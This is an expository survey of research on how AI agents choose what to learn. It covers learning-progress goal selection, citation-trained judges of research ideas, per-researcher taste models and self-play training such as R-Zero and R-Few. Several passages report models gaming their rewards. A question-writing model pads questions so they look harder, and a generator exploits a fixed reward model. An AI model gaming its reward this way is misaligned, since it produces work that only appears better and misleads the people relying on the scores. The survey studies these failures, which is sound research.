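$C(g)$ is the predicted chance of success. If the old version gives "grow a lion" 10% and the new one gives it 35%, the estimated progress is 0.25, and the agent practises the goal more often. Goals with similar descriptions get similar predictions, so success with one animal also raises the predictions for animals the agent hasn't tried.

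Gaven and colleagues tested this in Little-Zoo, a text game in which the agent picks up objects, grows plants with water, and raises herbivores on plants and carnivores on other animals. Of the game's 25,000 goals, 80% were impossible because the scene lacked something they required, and only 0.1% involved carnivores. The agent, a very small language model called Flan-T5, trained for 500,000 attempts.

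MAGELLAN was the only method without human-made groups to reach a 90% success rate in every category. A method that used them learned faster, mainly because people had put all the impossible goals into one group that it could easily avoid. MAGELLAN had to discover which goals were impossible by trying them. Even late in training it chose a fifth of its goals at random, so about 16% of all attempts went to impossible ones. But random choices also keep the agent from giving up on a goal too early.

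On goals the agent had never practised, MAGELLAN's predictions were off by 11 percentage points on average. The method with human-made groups was off by 9 points. The method that tracked each goal separately was off by 53, because it assumed zero success on anything new. MAGELLAN's largest error was 30 points, on carnivore goals. Keeping the language model inside the predictor frozen gave poor results, so the model's general knowledge wasn't enough. Experience in the game also had to change how it grouped the goals.

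OMNI and MAGELLAN therefore solve different problems. MAGELLAN doesn't assess whether a skill is worth learning, so it would have the agent practise a pointless one if the agent was improving at it. But it could probably have avoided OMNI's mistake with synonyms, because repeated failures at "gather wood" would have lowered its prediction for that task. Little-Zoo is a small, well-structured environment, and Gaven and colleagues advise against generalising their results to real open-ended learning.

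### Whether language models share people's interests

*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) is an early test of the assumption behind OMNI. It compared five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 175 people in a potion-brewing game. Over 144 turns, players chose freely among six potions and tried to find each recipe. They received no reward for learning more recipes and were not told about the test at the end.

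People gradually explored and learned, in ways that varied from person to person. Most models either found one recipe and kept repeating it or performed surprisingly badly, and separate runs of the same model looked much alike. Asking the models to reason step by step, or to act as the students in the original study, helped only a little. This counts against OMNI, but only indirectly, because OMNI's language model advises a separate learner and is explicitly prompted for as many different skills as possible, which should discourage repetition.

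Evidence from mathematics is more favourable. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (Gangloff, 2026) used Mathlib, a large library of Lean proofs, to identify theorems that mathematicians had singled out by listing them among a file's main results, including them in a list of important theorems, or naming them. The table shows how well three methods separated these theorems from unselected ones in the same field, measured by AUROC.

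| Method | Main results | Important lists | Named theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, reading the statement only | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Measurable features, weighted to fit mathematicians' choices | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Both together | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.84 |

The language model, Qwen2.5-32B, was not trained on these choices, so it had evidently learned something about mathematicians' taste elsewhere. The features, such as the length of the proof and the range of fields it draws on, did about as well. When the model could also read the proofs, it matched the features on main results and named theorems and did better than them on the lists. Gangloff attributes its advantage on the lists to knowledge of the canon, the results that people teach and survey as landmarks.

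*Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) objects to OMNI on the grounds that an agent exploring something new has no canon to rely on, and that it is unclear whether a language model can tell a promising direction from a dead end where people have no intuitions yet. Gangloff's results don't answer this objection, because Mathlib consists of mathematics that people have already worked out. But adding the fitted features improved the predictions even when the model had read the proofs, which suggests that human choices contain information that a prompt alone doesn't draw out. One way to use that information is to train a judge on explicit signals of worth, such as citations.

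*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) makes a different criticism of current language-model agents, that they explore by chance rather than out of curiosity. It describes a curious agent as one that predicts how its environment will respond, updates those predictions from experience, and chooses actions for the improvement it expects. MAGELLAN does some of this, since it learns to predict its own success and uses those predictions to choose goals. OMNI updates its measure of learning progress from experience, but not its standard for what is interesting.

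### Cheap to start and hard to correct

OMNI uses very few seed labels. The Crafter prompt had three worked examples containing 45 labels of "interesting" or "boring", the BabyAI prompt had 15 labels, and the kitchen prompt had none. By comparison, Yuan and colleagues needed 1,630 examples to train their judge. The rest of OMNI's human input came from the language model's training text and the few sentences describing the aim. Nobody labelled tasks while the learner trained, and a new environment needed only a new prompt.

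This also means that the handover is almost complete from the start. The model's verdicts change as the prompt's list of mastered tasks changes, but pretraining and the rest of the prompt fix the standard behind them. If the software agent's interest model undervalued security fixes, a year of experience would not correct this. The engineers couldn't trace the bias to a set of bad labels and replace them, so they would have to reword the prompt or switch models, then check what else had changed.

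The engineers might also have trouble noticing. Crafter's learner took regular tests on every task, including those it hardly practised, so neglect showed up in the scores. In an open-ended system like OMNI-EPIC, a task that the model never proposes or immediately discards gets no score. The engineers would see a steady stream of new skills and have to think of the missing ones themselves.

Zhang and colleagues expected their interest model to fail if a system optimised hard against it. For instance, a task generator trained to score well on the model might learn to produce tasks that only look interesting. They proposed having people rate the model's judgements and fine-tuning it on those ratings as often as necessary, much as developers train chatbots on human preferences. Neither they nor Faldor and colleagues tried this.

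## Learning from citations which research ideas to pursue

OMNI judged what was interesting using a language model that nobody had trained for the purpose. Citations are more explicit evidence of what scientists value. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) used citations to train a model that judges research ideas, then used that judge to train a second model that proposes them. They call the method reinforcement learning from community feedback, because the labels come from what many researchers already do, without paid annotators. The software agent's company may have similar data, such as a record of how many teams adopted each tool its engineers wrote.

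Even with better verifiers, AI agents would still need to judge which research ideas are worth pursuing. A proof checker can confirm a theorem but not whether it was worth proving. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) therefore treats choosing what deserves evaluation as a separate problem that comes before checking the results.

### Pairs of papers as seed labels

Tong and colleagues started with 2.1 million papers published up to 2024 on the public research archive arXiv. A program paired papers from the same narrow subject and about the same date, because older papers have had more time to collect citations and some fields cite more than others. The paper with more citations counted as the better one. The program kept a pair only if the difference was at least 8 citations and at least 30% of the higher count. For example, it would drop a pair with 40 and 30 citations,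 because the difference of 10 is less than 30% of 40. This produced 720,341 pairs, 83% of them in physics.

The judge is a language model that reads the two papers' titles, abstracts and publication dates, reasons in writing, and picks the paper it predicts has more citations. It makes eight attempts at each pair. Each attempt earns the standard reward of 1 or 0, and training makes attempts that score above the average of the eight more likely. A pair contributes nothing to training if all eight attempts get the same reward.

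As in STaR, the reward doesn't depend on the quality of the reasoning. In one case, the judge compared a new training algorithm with a method for generating training data. It correctly picked the algorithm as the more cited, on the grounds that such algorithms stay useful while data generation methods change quickly. That is a sensible reason to expect more citations, but it would apply even if the algorithm didn't work.

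### How well the judge predicts citations

The main test used 1,000 new pairs of papers with larger differences in citations, of at least 32 and at least half the higher count. The model had to pick the more cited paper in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%. Training raised the accuracy of Qwen3-30B, an open model of moderate size, from 69.7% to 82.7%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 81.6% without this training. Qwen's lead of about one point could be due to chance, and GPT-5.4 did better in computer science, scoring 87.5% to Qwen's 83.5%. Qwen's 13-point gain is better evidence that the labels were useful and the model learned from them.

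Tong and colleagues also tested the judge on later papers and on other measures of success.

| Test of the 30B judge | Pairs | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, papers up to 2024 | 1,000 | 69.7 | 82.7 |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 904 | 71.7 | 83.1 |
| Peer reviewers' scores at a machine-learning conference | 611 | 76.8 | 88.5 |
| Online attention, including news and social media | 599 | 78.1 | 86.3 |
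| Citations, biology papers from another archive | 160 | 65.0 | 70.6 |

The result for 2025 is unlikely to come from memory, because accuracy also rose, from 69.6% to 81.4%, on papers from September to December, which appeared after the original Qwen model was released. The peer-review test was fairly easy, since it compared papers from the top and bottom tenths of each year's scores. The gain in biology is only nine pairs.

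Some of the ability carried over between fields. A judge trained only on computer science improved from 64.4% to 70.9% in physics, while one trained on all fields reached 81.2%. P(IK), the estimate of whether a model knows an answer, also carried over unevenly. A company that trained a judge on the adoption of its database tools could expect it to help somewhat in choosing display tools, but less than a judge trained on labels for display tools.

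### Whether citations measure worth

Tong and colleagues define a paper's potential impact as the total number of citations it is expected to receive over time. They justify using citations with the philosopher David Hume's argument that a standard of taste can emerge from the joint verdict of qualified judges. The argument is reasonable as far as citations express a considered verdict, but researchers also cite papers because a topic is crowded, an author is famous or a method is in fashion.

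Pairing papers by subject reduces the effect of crowded topics, but a subject such as machine learning is still very broad. To control for topic more strictly, Tong and colleagues tested the judge on 245 pairs whose titles and abstracts were similar in meaning. To control for author fame, they used 541 pairs in which both papers were linked to the same computer scientist and had appeared in the same subject and quarter of the year. Training raised accuracy by 8.3 to 11.8 points across the two tests and two model sizes. The judge isn't given authors' names, and these results make it unlikely that it has merely learned to recognise the topics of famous professors. But two papers by one professor can have different co-authors, and one may get far more publicity. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that their controls can't remove every bias.

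It is harder to rule out that the judge learned to recognise what is fashionable. The citation counts for the 2025 papers date from July 2026, so even the oldest had only about 19 months to collect citations, and a judge could do well on them by recognising what is currently in demand. Its success at predicting online attention is consistent with that explanation. Many of the training papers had much longer to collect citations, so the judge probably learned more than passing trends, but a paper whose importance has yet to be recognised is still labelled the worse of its pair in training. Tong and colleagues suggest modelling how citations develop over the years to catch such cases. *TastyBench*, a 2025 test that measures research taste by how quickly papers are cited, suggests that its own measure is flawed.

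The company's adoption records would have the same weaknesses. Many teams may use a tool because it came preinstalled, and few may use an excellent security check because most don't know they need it.

### A tournament among the model's own ideas

The second model reads the title and abstract of a published paper and proposes a follow-up study. There is no citation count for an idea that nobody has published, so the judge compares the model's ideas with one another in a round-robin tournament. The reward for idea $i$ is its win rate:

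$$r_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} s(i,j)$$

$G$ is the number of ideas, and $s(i,j)$ is 1 if the judge picks idea $i$ over idea $j$ and 0 otherwise. Suppose that the published paper describes a way to find records lost during a database move, and the model proposes four follow-ups. The judge makes six comparisons, with these results:

| Idea | Wins against | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A: prevent the losses in any type of database | B, C, D | 1 |
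| B: find lost records while the move is still running | C, D | 0.67 |
| C: make the existing check twice as fast | D | 0.33 |
| D: repeat the study on one more database product | – | 0 |

Training makes ideas like A and B more likely and ideas like C and D less likely. The average reward is always one half, because every comparison has one winner and one loser. If all four ideas were worthless, the least bad one would still earn 1, so the model can't learn from this reward that none of its ideas is worth pursuing. The average also can't show whether the ideas are getting better, so measuring progress requires an outside comparison.

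In the experiment, the proposer wrote eight ideas for each of 4,000 highly cited papers from January to July 2025. The smaller, 4B version of the judge made all the comparisons and stayed fixed while the proposer changed. People had supplied the citations and the starting papers, but nobody rated the new ideas during training.

Three language models, GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, then compared the trained 30B proposer's ideas with those of the same model before training, and a majority vote decided which were better. The table also shows the results when the reward came from a judge without citation training.

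| Source of the reward | Wins on papers from January–July 2025 (%) | Wins on papers from August–December 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge trained on citations | 81.5 | 83.0 |
| Same model without citation training | 73.0 | 70.5 |

Two equally good models would each win about 50% of their contests. Against that baseline, most of the improvement came from training against a general-purpose judge, and the citation labels added 8.5 and 12.5 points. The trained proposer also won 54.2% of its contests with the three larger models, up from 30.3% before training, although it lost to Gemini 3 Pro more often than it won. These models also formed the panel, so each helped judge its own contests.

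The panel's task was to predict which idea would have more citations, so the win rates measure predicted popularity. Tong and colleagues report that the panel agrees with real citation counts on 84.4% of published pairs, but nobody carried out any of the proposed studies. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), judges that read only the final text also can't tell whether someone has checked a claim of novelty, so they may favour an idea that hides earlier work over one that cites it. In one pilot case, the judge took a citation as a sign that the idea lacked originality. Giving the judge access to a literature search did not solve the problem.

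### From published papers to untried ideas

Ranking published papers is easier than choosing what to try. Someone has already judged each published project worth doing and found something to report, and the abstract often includes the results. A proposal has no results, and its experiment may be unable to answer the question.

Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested in *SoundnessBench* whether models can detect such faults in advance. They turned 1,099 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference into proposals by removing the results. Peer reviewers had rated 641 of these papers high for soundness and 458 low. Twelve models then judged whether each proposed experiment could properly test its hypothesis.

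With an ordinary prompt, the models approved 91.8% of the sound proposals on average, but also 74.0% of the unsound ones. If half of an agent's proposals were unsound, about 45% of those that passed a filter with these error rates would still be unsound. Under a stricter prompt, which told the models to reject a proposal unless it was clearly strong, they approved only 19.9% of the unsound proposals but also just 36.2% of the sound ones. GPT-5.4 rejected every proposal under this prompt, while Claude Opus 4.6 became more balanced.

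The reviewers had seen the full papers, so their marks may reflect results that the models couldn't see. Ho and colleagues therefore had machine-learning researchers judge 327 of the proposals without seeing results. The models still approved 64.8% of the proposals that these researchers judged unsound. They missed subtler faults but could recognise gross errors. When Ho and colleagues replaced the experiments in 100 sound proposals with ones that plainly didn't fit the hypothesis, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. The study doesn't measure how well people would do at the same task, and it covers only machine learning.

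*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) compares models with human researchers on a related task, choosing the better of two proposals for AI safety research. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with experienced researchers' preferences on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. With so few pairs, the model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way. A commenter on *TASTE* objected that the researchers seemed to have spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and that the model had used little reasoning and no web search.

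Neither study tested the judge that Tong and colleagues trained. But citation training doesn't directly address these weaknesses, and Tong and colleagues leave the feasibility of experiments to future work. An agent would need a separate check for soundness, or at least a small trial before committing to an idea.

One defence of a judge like Tong's is that the community's choices are a better guide than they may seem. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu et al., 2026) gave six models access to the literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The proposals matched the ideas in those papers only 18% as well as the papers matched one another. The models often found the same problems as the researchers but rarely the same concrete approaches. Experts who didn't know the source of the ideas gave the lowest ratings to those that no human paper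 shared. This suggests that a model currently gains little by departing from the community, though the experts belong to that community and may share its blind spots.

### Learning one researcher's preferences

Citations combine the choices of many people, who may disagree strongly about what is valuable. *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment* (2026) analysed scientists' ratings of published papers.

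In the analysis, differences between the raters accounted for 61% of the variation in ratings, and differences between the papers and journals accounted for only 7%. Raters differed mostly in how much weight they gave to different qualities, and much less in how strict they were. One person's seed labels may therefore depend more on that person than on the ideas.

Learning one person's preferences is useful if the agent works for that person. In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a separate idea generator for each of five raters, two human PhD researchers and three language models. Each rated the same 2,000 ideas, written in response to 400 research requests. These ratings trained a reward model. A small model, Qwen3-8B, then learned to propose ideas that the reward model scored highly. The reward model stayed fixed during this stage, and the raters gave no further ratings.

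A separate quality judge marked each idea from 0 to 4 for faithfulness to the literature, novelty, feasibility, significance and coherence. The reward was

$$R = s_{\text{taste}} - \sum_{d=1}^{5} \frac{4-q_d}{4} - p$$

where $s_{\text{taste}}$ is the reward model's score, $q_d$ is the mark for quality $d$, and $p$ is a penalty for excessive length or the wrong format. An idea with a taste score of 1.5 and quality marks of 4, 3, 4, 2 and 3 loses one point and earns 0.5. Before scoring an idea for taste, another model also rewrote it in neutral language so that boastful wording would not help. The quality judge proved essential. When Gu and colleagues left it out, the resulting generator lost 69 of 76 comparisons with the full version, because a model can learn to exploit a fixed reward.

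The table shows how often each reward model put two ideas in the order that the human researcher preferred.

| Source of the training ratings | Agreement with PhD researcher 1 (%) | Agreement with PhD researcher 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The same researcher | 76.6 | 80.0 |
| The other PhD researcher | 74.7 | 74.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 67.1 | 62.0 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 60.5 | 53.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54.4 | 45.8 |

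The researchers' own ratings gave the best predictions, but the other human's ratings came close. Language models' ratings worked much less well, though this may be partly because the reward models trained on them were also given a literature review. In the final test, the two researchers preferred their own generator's ideas to those of GPT-4.1, an older model, in 19 and 17 of 30 comparisons, results that could easily be due to chance.

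Two thousand ratings are a lot to ask of one person. *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) needed only 15 comparisons per researcher because it started from a model of the wider community's preferences. That model scores proposals on six criteria, including novelty and generality. During training, a "teacher" model uses later evidence, such as citations and follow-up work, to correct the scoring rules. The judge that applies these rules gets only information available at the time of the proposal, so its task is closer to the choice an agent faces.

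The 15 comparisons then adjust the weights of the criteria and add rules for individual exceptions. If proposal A is two points ahead of B on novelty and one point behind on generality, a researcher who weights both criteria equally prefers A, while one who gives generality three times the weight prefers B. Fan and colleagues found such opposite preferences among seven quantum-computing researchers, and the method could reproduce them.

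### Why seed labels age

TIGER's reward models reflect what each researcher preferred at the time of rating, and Gu and colleagues leave changing preferences to future work. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, show why this could matter. They asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. In each round, everyone rated six AI-generated ideas and one idea from a published paper. The published idea was the same both times, but the researchers did not know it would be.

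Between the rounds, Zhang and colleagues fitted an AI evaluator to the first ratings and used it to choose the AI ideas for the second round. These ideas scored 0.29 points higher on a ten-point scale than those in the first round, but an idea that was kept unchanged in both rounds gained 0.44 points. After subtracting each researcher's change on the unchanged idea, the AI ideas' scores fell by 0.16 points, so there was effectively no gain.

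The evidence for a general rise in ratings is weak. The 95% confidence interval for the unchanged idea's gain runs from −0.12 to 1.01, so the true average change could be zero. The corrected result does not rule out a modest real improvement either, and there was less room for improvement because nearly half of the AI ideas appeared in both rounds. The study shows more clearly that individual ratings are unstable. The researchers' two ratings of the same idea agreed only moderately, with a reliability of 0.59 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The relative importance they gave to qualities such as originality and clarity did not change significantly over these few weeks.

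Engineers who train the software agent's judgement could take the same precaution. Each time they grade new jobs, they could regrade a few old ones without knowing which they are. If the grades for the old jobs have risen as much as those for the new ones, the agent has probably not improved. Repeating several jobs would work better than repeating a single idea, as in the Duke study, because one person's change of mind about one job is weak evidence.

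Citation labels are easier to renew, since researchers keep citing papers whether or not anyone is training a judge. Tong's judge remained accurate on papers from the year after its training data ended, but that is weak evidence of how accurate it would be after five years, when the field may value different work. Its developers would have to retrain it on newer pairs to keep it current, but the most recent papers, which best reflect current priorities, have had the least time to collect citations.

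## R-Few: a small set of human examples inside self-play

Engineers can keep an agent's judgement current by retraining it on fresh labels, or by keeping some human-made examples, called anchor data, in the training loop for as long as it runs. For instance, the software agent could invent most of its own database exercises while the engineers mix in a few real migrations whose correct result they know. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* with R-Few, a system in which a language model writes most of its own practice questions but keeps returning to a small set of human ones.

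### Where the answers come from

Self-play is training in which a model sets tasks for itself or for a copy of itself. People don't have to write the questions, but the training still needs a source of correct answers.

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gets its answer keys by running code, so they don't depend on the model's opinion. Each task consists of a short Python program, an input and the resulting output. One model proposes a task and then has to work out a missing part, such as the output or the program itself. This training used no human questions and raised a 7B model's average on mathematics tests by 10.9 points.

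*SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) takes the answers to its questions from 20,000 documents. The model reads a passage and writes a question that the passage answers, then tries to answer it without the passage. Given a text about the sizes of the Sun and Moon, it first asked for the Moon's diameter, and later in training asked how far away a star must be for an alien moon to eclipse it perfectly.

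*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) starts with two copies of the same model, a challenger that writes mathematics questions and a solver that answers them. It uses neither code nor documents. Each round runs as follows.

1. The challenger writes questions, and the solver answers each one ten times. The most common answer becomes the key.
2. Reinforcement learning rewards the challenger for questions on which about half the answers match the key, with a penalty for questions that resemble others in the same batch.
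3. The trained challenger writes 8,000 new questions. A program keeps those on which three to seven of the ten answers match the key.
4. Reinforcement learning trains the solver on these questions, rewarding answers that match the key.

Before the penalty for repetition, the challenger's reward is

$$r = 1 - 2\,|p - 0.5|$$

where $p$ is the share of answers that match the key. R-Few uses the same formula with eight answers per question. If 4 of 8 match, the challenger earns 1. If 6 match, $p$ is 0.75 and it earns 0.5, and if all 8 match it earns nothing. Absolute Zero instead pays $1-p$, or nothing if the model always or never succeeds. SPICE's reward also peaks at one half but falls off more gently. The table compares the three formulas.

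| Answers that match the key, of 8 | R-Zero and R-Few | Absolute Zero | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.82 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |

When Liu and colleagues tried all three rewards inside SPICE, the model averaged 44.9% with their own, 43.6% with R-Zero's and 40.7% with Absolute Zero's. Giving the highest reward to tasks that the model almost never solves seems to be a mistake, even when the answer key is good. A middling success rate is only a rough substitute for learning progress, which OMNI measures directly.

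Another problem with R-Zero's reward is that each question's answer key comes from a vote, which is less reliable when the answers are split. The challenger earns the full reward for a question that splits the answers in half, even if the question is just ambiguous, so it learns to write questions whose keys are more likely to be wrong. Huang and colleagues sampled 200 questions from each of the first three rounds and compared the keys with GPT-4o's answers, which they treated as correct. The share of correct keys fell from 79% in the first round to 69% in the second and 63% in the third, so more than a third of the third-round questions rewarded a wrong answer.

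The solver still improved at first. The 4B version's average mathematics score rose from 42.6% to 49.1% over three rounds, then fell to 46.5% in the fourth. A 0.6B model peaked after one round. He and colleagues saw a similar decline when they used majority votes as the reward. *CoVerRL* calls this kind of failure, in which a vote reinforces shared errors, a consensus trap.

### R-Few's two changes

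The human examples in R-Few come from WebInstruct, a collection of about 232,000 questions and answers gathered from the web. Yu and colleagues drew a random 1% of it (about 2,300 examples) for one version and 5% (about 11,600) for another.

The first change is to the challenger's prompt, which includes between zero and five randomly chosen human examples each time it writes a question. When given examples, the challenger tends to write the kinds of question that people ask. Otherwise it works as in R-Zero and can write any kind of question.

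The second change is that the solver trains on human and invented questions together. It attempts each question eight times, and a program keeps the questions on which it succeeds three, four or five times (a success rate between 30% and 70%). The human questions get extra weight because there are few of them and the solver might otherwise forget what it learned from them.

The human questions come with answers, but the answer key for an invented question is still the solver's majority vote. Suppose the software agent invents an exercise about copying dates and confuses the day with the month in five of eight attempts, so the wrong version wins the vote. The exercise passes the filter with an apparent success rate of 63%, and training rewards the mistake. Training on a real migration that contains dates would counteract this, but only if the engineers happened to include one. Yu and colleagues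 don't report how often R-Few's votes were right, so it isn't clear whether the human examples slowed the decline that Huang and colleagues found.

The challenger's exact reward is also unclear. Yu and colleagues describe an extra term that rewards questions for being close to the human examples, but they leave it out of both the printed formula and the algorithm. If the term was active in training, it may partly explain R-Few's stability, and anyone who rebuilds the system from the printed formula could get a different result.

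### The results

The table shows average scores on nine tests, five in mathematics and four in general reasoning. General-Reasoner is the fully supervised comparison, trained on all of WebInstruct.

| System | Qwen3-4B (%) | Qwen3-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| Absolute Zero | 46.9 | 52.8 |
| R-Zero | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| SPICE | 51.4 | 55.4 |
| R-Few, 1% of the human data | 49.9 | 55.1 |
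| R-Few, 5% of the human data | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner, all of the human data | 54.3 | 56.0 |

With the larger model, R-Few slightly outscored the fully supervised General-Reasoner while using a twentieth of the human data. That lead depends on a single test, the AMC school mathematics competition, on which R-Few scored 72.3% and General-Reasoner 64.8%. On the other eight tests, General-Reasoner led 54.9% to 54.8%, so the two are better described as about equal. With the smaller model, R-Few trailed General-Reasoner by 3.6 points and SPICE by 0.7.

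Small differences in this table mean little. Yu and colleagues copied the SPICE and Absolute Zero scores from the SPICE paper and ran R-Zero themselves. Liu and colleagues had also run R-Zero on the 4B model, and on the same nine tests their scores average 46.6%, not 48.2%. If two runs of one method can differ by 1.6 points, a gap of 0.7 between SPICE and R-Few doesn't settle which is better. R-Few's 3.0-point lead over R-Zero on the 8B model is more convincing, since both teams' R-Zero runs averaged 53.7% there. (The abstract gives 3.0 points as the gain in mathematics, but that is the gain over all nine tests. In mathematics it was 3.4.)

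The more serious gap is that Yu and colleagues didn't train a model on the 11,600 human examples alone, without self-play. In the R-Zero experiments, ordinary reinforcement learning on a labelled set of mathematics problems brought the 4B model to 49.0%, close to R-Zero's best score of 49.1%. Much of R-Few's advantage over R-Zero could therefore come from direct practice on human questions rather than from any steadying effect on self-play.

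Yu and colleagues removed three other parts of the 8B system, one at a time. Leaving the challenger untrained did the most damage, lowering the mathematics average by 3.0 points, from 71.0% to 68.0%, and the general average by 1.5, from 38.9% to 37.4%. The paper's text gives these losses as 1.9 and 1.0 points, but those are the losses from leaving out the challenger's warm-up, a short stage of fine-tuning that teaches it the required format. Removing the solver's selection of questions of medium difficulty lowered the averages by 1.9 and 0.8 points. None of these tests removed the human examples from only the challenger's prompt or only the solver's training, so we can't tell where they helped most.

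### Longer questions, but not more varied ones

Self-play can also fail because the questions become too similar. Yu and colleagues measured variety by counting distinct pairs of neighbouring words. R-Zero's questions fell from 35 to below 20 on this measure in the first 50 training steps. The figure then recovered, but only as the questions became extremely long. Longer text contains more distinct word pairs even if its content is no more varied. They regard the added length as reward hacking, since padding makes a question look more varied and harder. R-Few's questions stayed steady in both length and variety.

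Both systems' questions became harder, as measured by how often the untrained 8B model got them wrong. Yu and colleagues attribute R-Zero's increase in difficulty mainly to longer questions and R-Few's to deeper reasoning. The steady length of R-Few's questions supports that explanation but doesn't prove it, since a short question can also be hard because of a flaw, such as a missing condition.

Later work gives reason to distrust word counts as a measure of variety. *R-Diverse* (2026) attributes a "diversity illusion" to two limits of R-Zero's penalty. The penalty compares questions only within a batch, so the challenger can return to the same kinds of question in later rounds. It also compares wording rather than reasoning, so a question about trains and one about water pipes can count as different even if both require adding two rates. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM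 Co-Evolution* (2026) likewise found that R-Zero's questions stopped developing early in training and that standard word-based measures did not detect this. Keeping the questions varied raised the 8B solver's average by 4.4 points. R-Few's flat curve therefore rules out the crude collapse seen in R-Zero, but its questions could still be testing the same few skills.

### Steering by the choice of examples

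Anchor data also lets people influence what the model becomes good at. Yu and colleagues trained separate versions of the model, each with human examples from one field, then tested each version across many fields. Examples usually helped most in their own field. Mathematics examples were the most widely useful, and the results showed strong links between mathematics and physics and between business and economics.

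The choice of documents had a similar effect in SPICE. With mathematical documents alone, the 4B model averaged 53.4% in mathematics and 29.8% in general reasoning. With general documents alone, it averaged 44.4% and 37.0%. Using both gave 50.6% and 35.0%, the best overall result but not the best in either area.

This is a useful form of control because nobody has to approve individual exercises. If the engineers want the software agent to improve at security fixes, they can include more of them among the anchor examples. OMNI's interest model doesn't offer this kind of control. The control is loose, however, because the engineers would choose only a direction. The agent would still decide what to practise within it and what counts as correct for the exercises it invents.

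### What keeps self-play from declining

R-Few's solver trained for 100 steps, and Yu and colleagues claim only that it plateaued later than R-Zero, not that it avoided a plateau. Longer experiments with other systems suggest that performance can fall after a plateau. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, ran six self-training methods for 15 rounds on a 4B model, and performance rose, levelled off and then declined with all six. The run they examined most closely, an R-Zero loop, peaked at 43.0% in round 4 and fell to 28.9% by round 15. The share of problems it could solve at least once in eight attempts fell from 75.4% to 55.6%, so the model was losing solutions, not just becoming less reliable. The number of different correct solutions it found per problem nearly halved.

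Absolute Zero was one of the six, which means that a sound answer key did not prevent the decline. Wang and colleagues blame a lack of new information. After each round, they train a very small language model on that round's questions and answers, then measure how hard it finds the next round's text to predict:

$$C_t = \bar{\ell}(D_t) - \bar{\ell}(D_{t-1})$$

$D_t$ is the text from round $t$, and $\bar{\ell}$ is the small model's average difficulty in predicting each word or word fragment. If the old text scores 1.2 and the new text 1.5, the gain is 0.3. A gain near zero means the new round mostly repeats the old one. Wang and colleagues stop training once the gain has stayed below a tenth of its first value for two rounds. Across the six methods, this rule raised average accuracy from 39.0% to 46.3%, within a point of the result from picking the best round in hindsight.

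The rule needs no labels, so an agent could apply it to itself, but it detects only repetition. Confused or mistaken questions are also hard to predict, so a model that kept producing new nonsense could still register a gain.

Other work puts more weight on which questions enter training. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) compares a strict gate that admits or rejects each invented task with a better reward for the admitted tasks. Training stayed stable with the gate under every reward tested, even one based only on the solver's agreement with itself, while no reward tested prevented collapse without the gate. Surprisingly, giving the question writer access to the true answers sped up collapse when the solver still learned from its own agreement, because clean questions led the solver more quickly to answers that were consistent but wrong.

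That result bears on R-Few, which improves the challenger's questions but keeps the solver's vote. The two cases differ because R-Few's challenger sees human examples but not the answers to its own questions, and its solver also trains on human answers. R-Few's filter is also a kind of gate, but it selects questions by difficulty, measured by the solver's own votes, so an ill-posed question can get through.

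Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, kept self-play going for much longer. In their experience, the question writer eventually games its reward by producing needlessly complicated problems. They therefore had the model also act as a guide, scoring whether each problem is useful for reaching a goal. Lean checks every proof, so the guide's mistakes can only waste practice, as with the verifier's advice in Wu and Raghunathan's experiment. After 200 rounds, their 7B model solved more problems than a 671B model did with four attempts per problem.

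Even with a reliable check, self-training may not enable a model to solve new kinds of problems. Strozzi (2026), in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, trained a 4B model on its own solutions to small text-editing puzzles, using a program to verify them exactly. The trained model solved more puzzles than the original when both had eight attempts at each puzzle, but the original solved more when both had 64. Training had made good solutions more frequent without widening the range of puzzles the model could solve. The experiment was small, with four training runs of a few rounds each, and Strozzi cites longer reinforcement learning by another team that did produce new abilities.

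### How much outside data is enough

R-Few tested only two amounts of human data. With the 8B model, the first 2,300 examples coincided with a gain of 1.4 points over R-Zero, and another 9,300 added 1.6. With the 4B model, the gains were 1.7 and 0.8. The first examples were the most valuable per example, but two amounts are too few to show where the gains level off.

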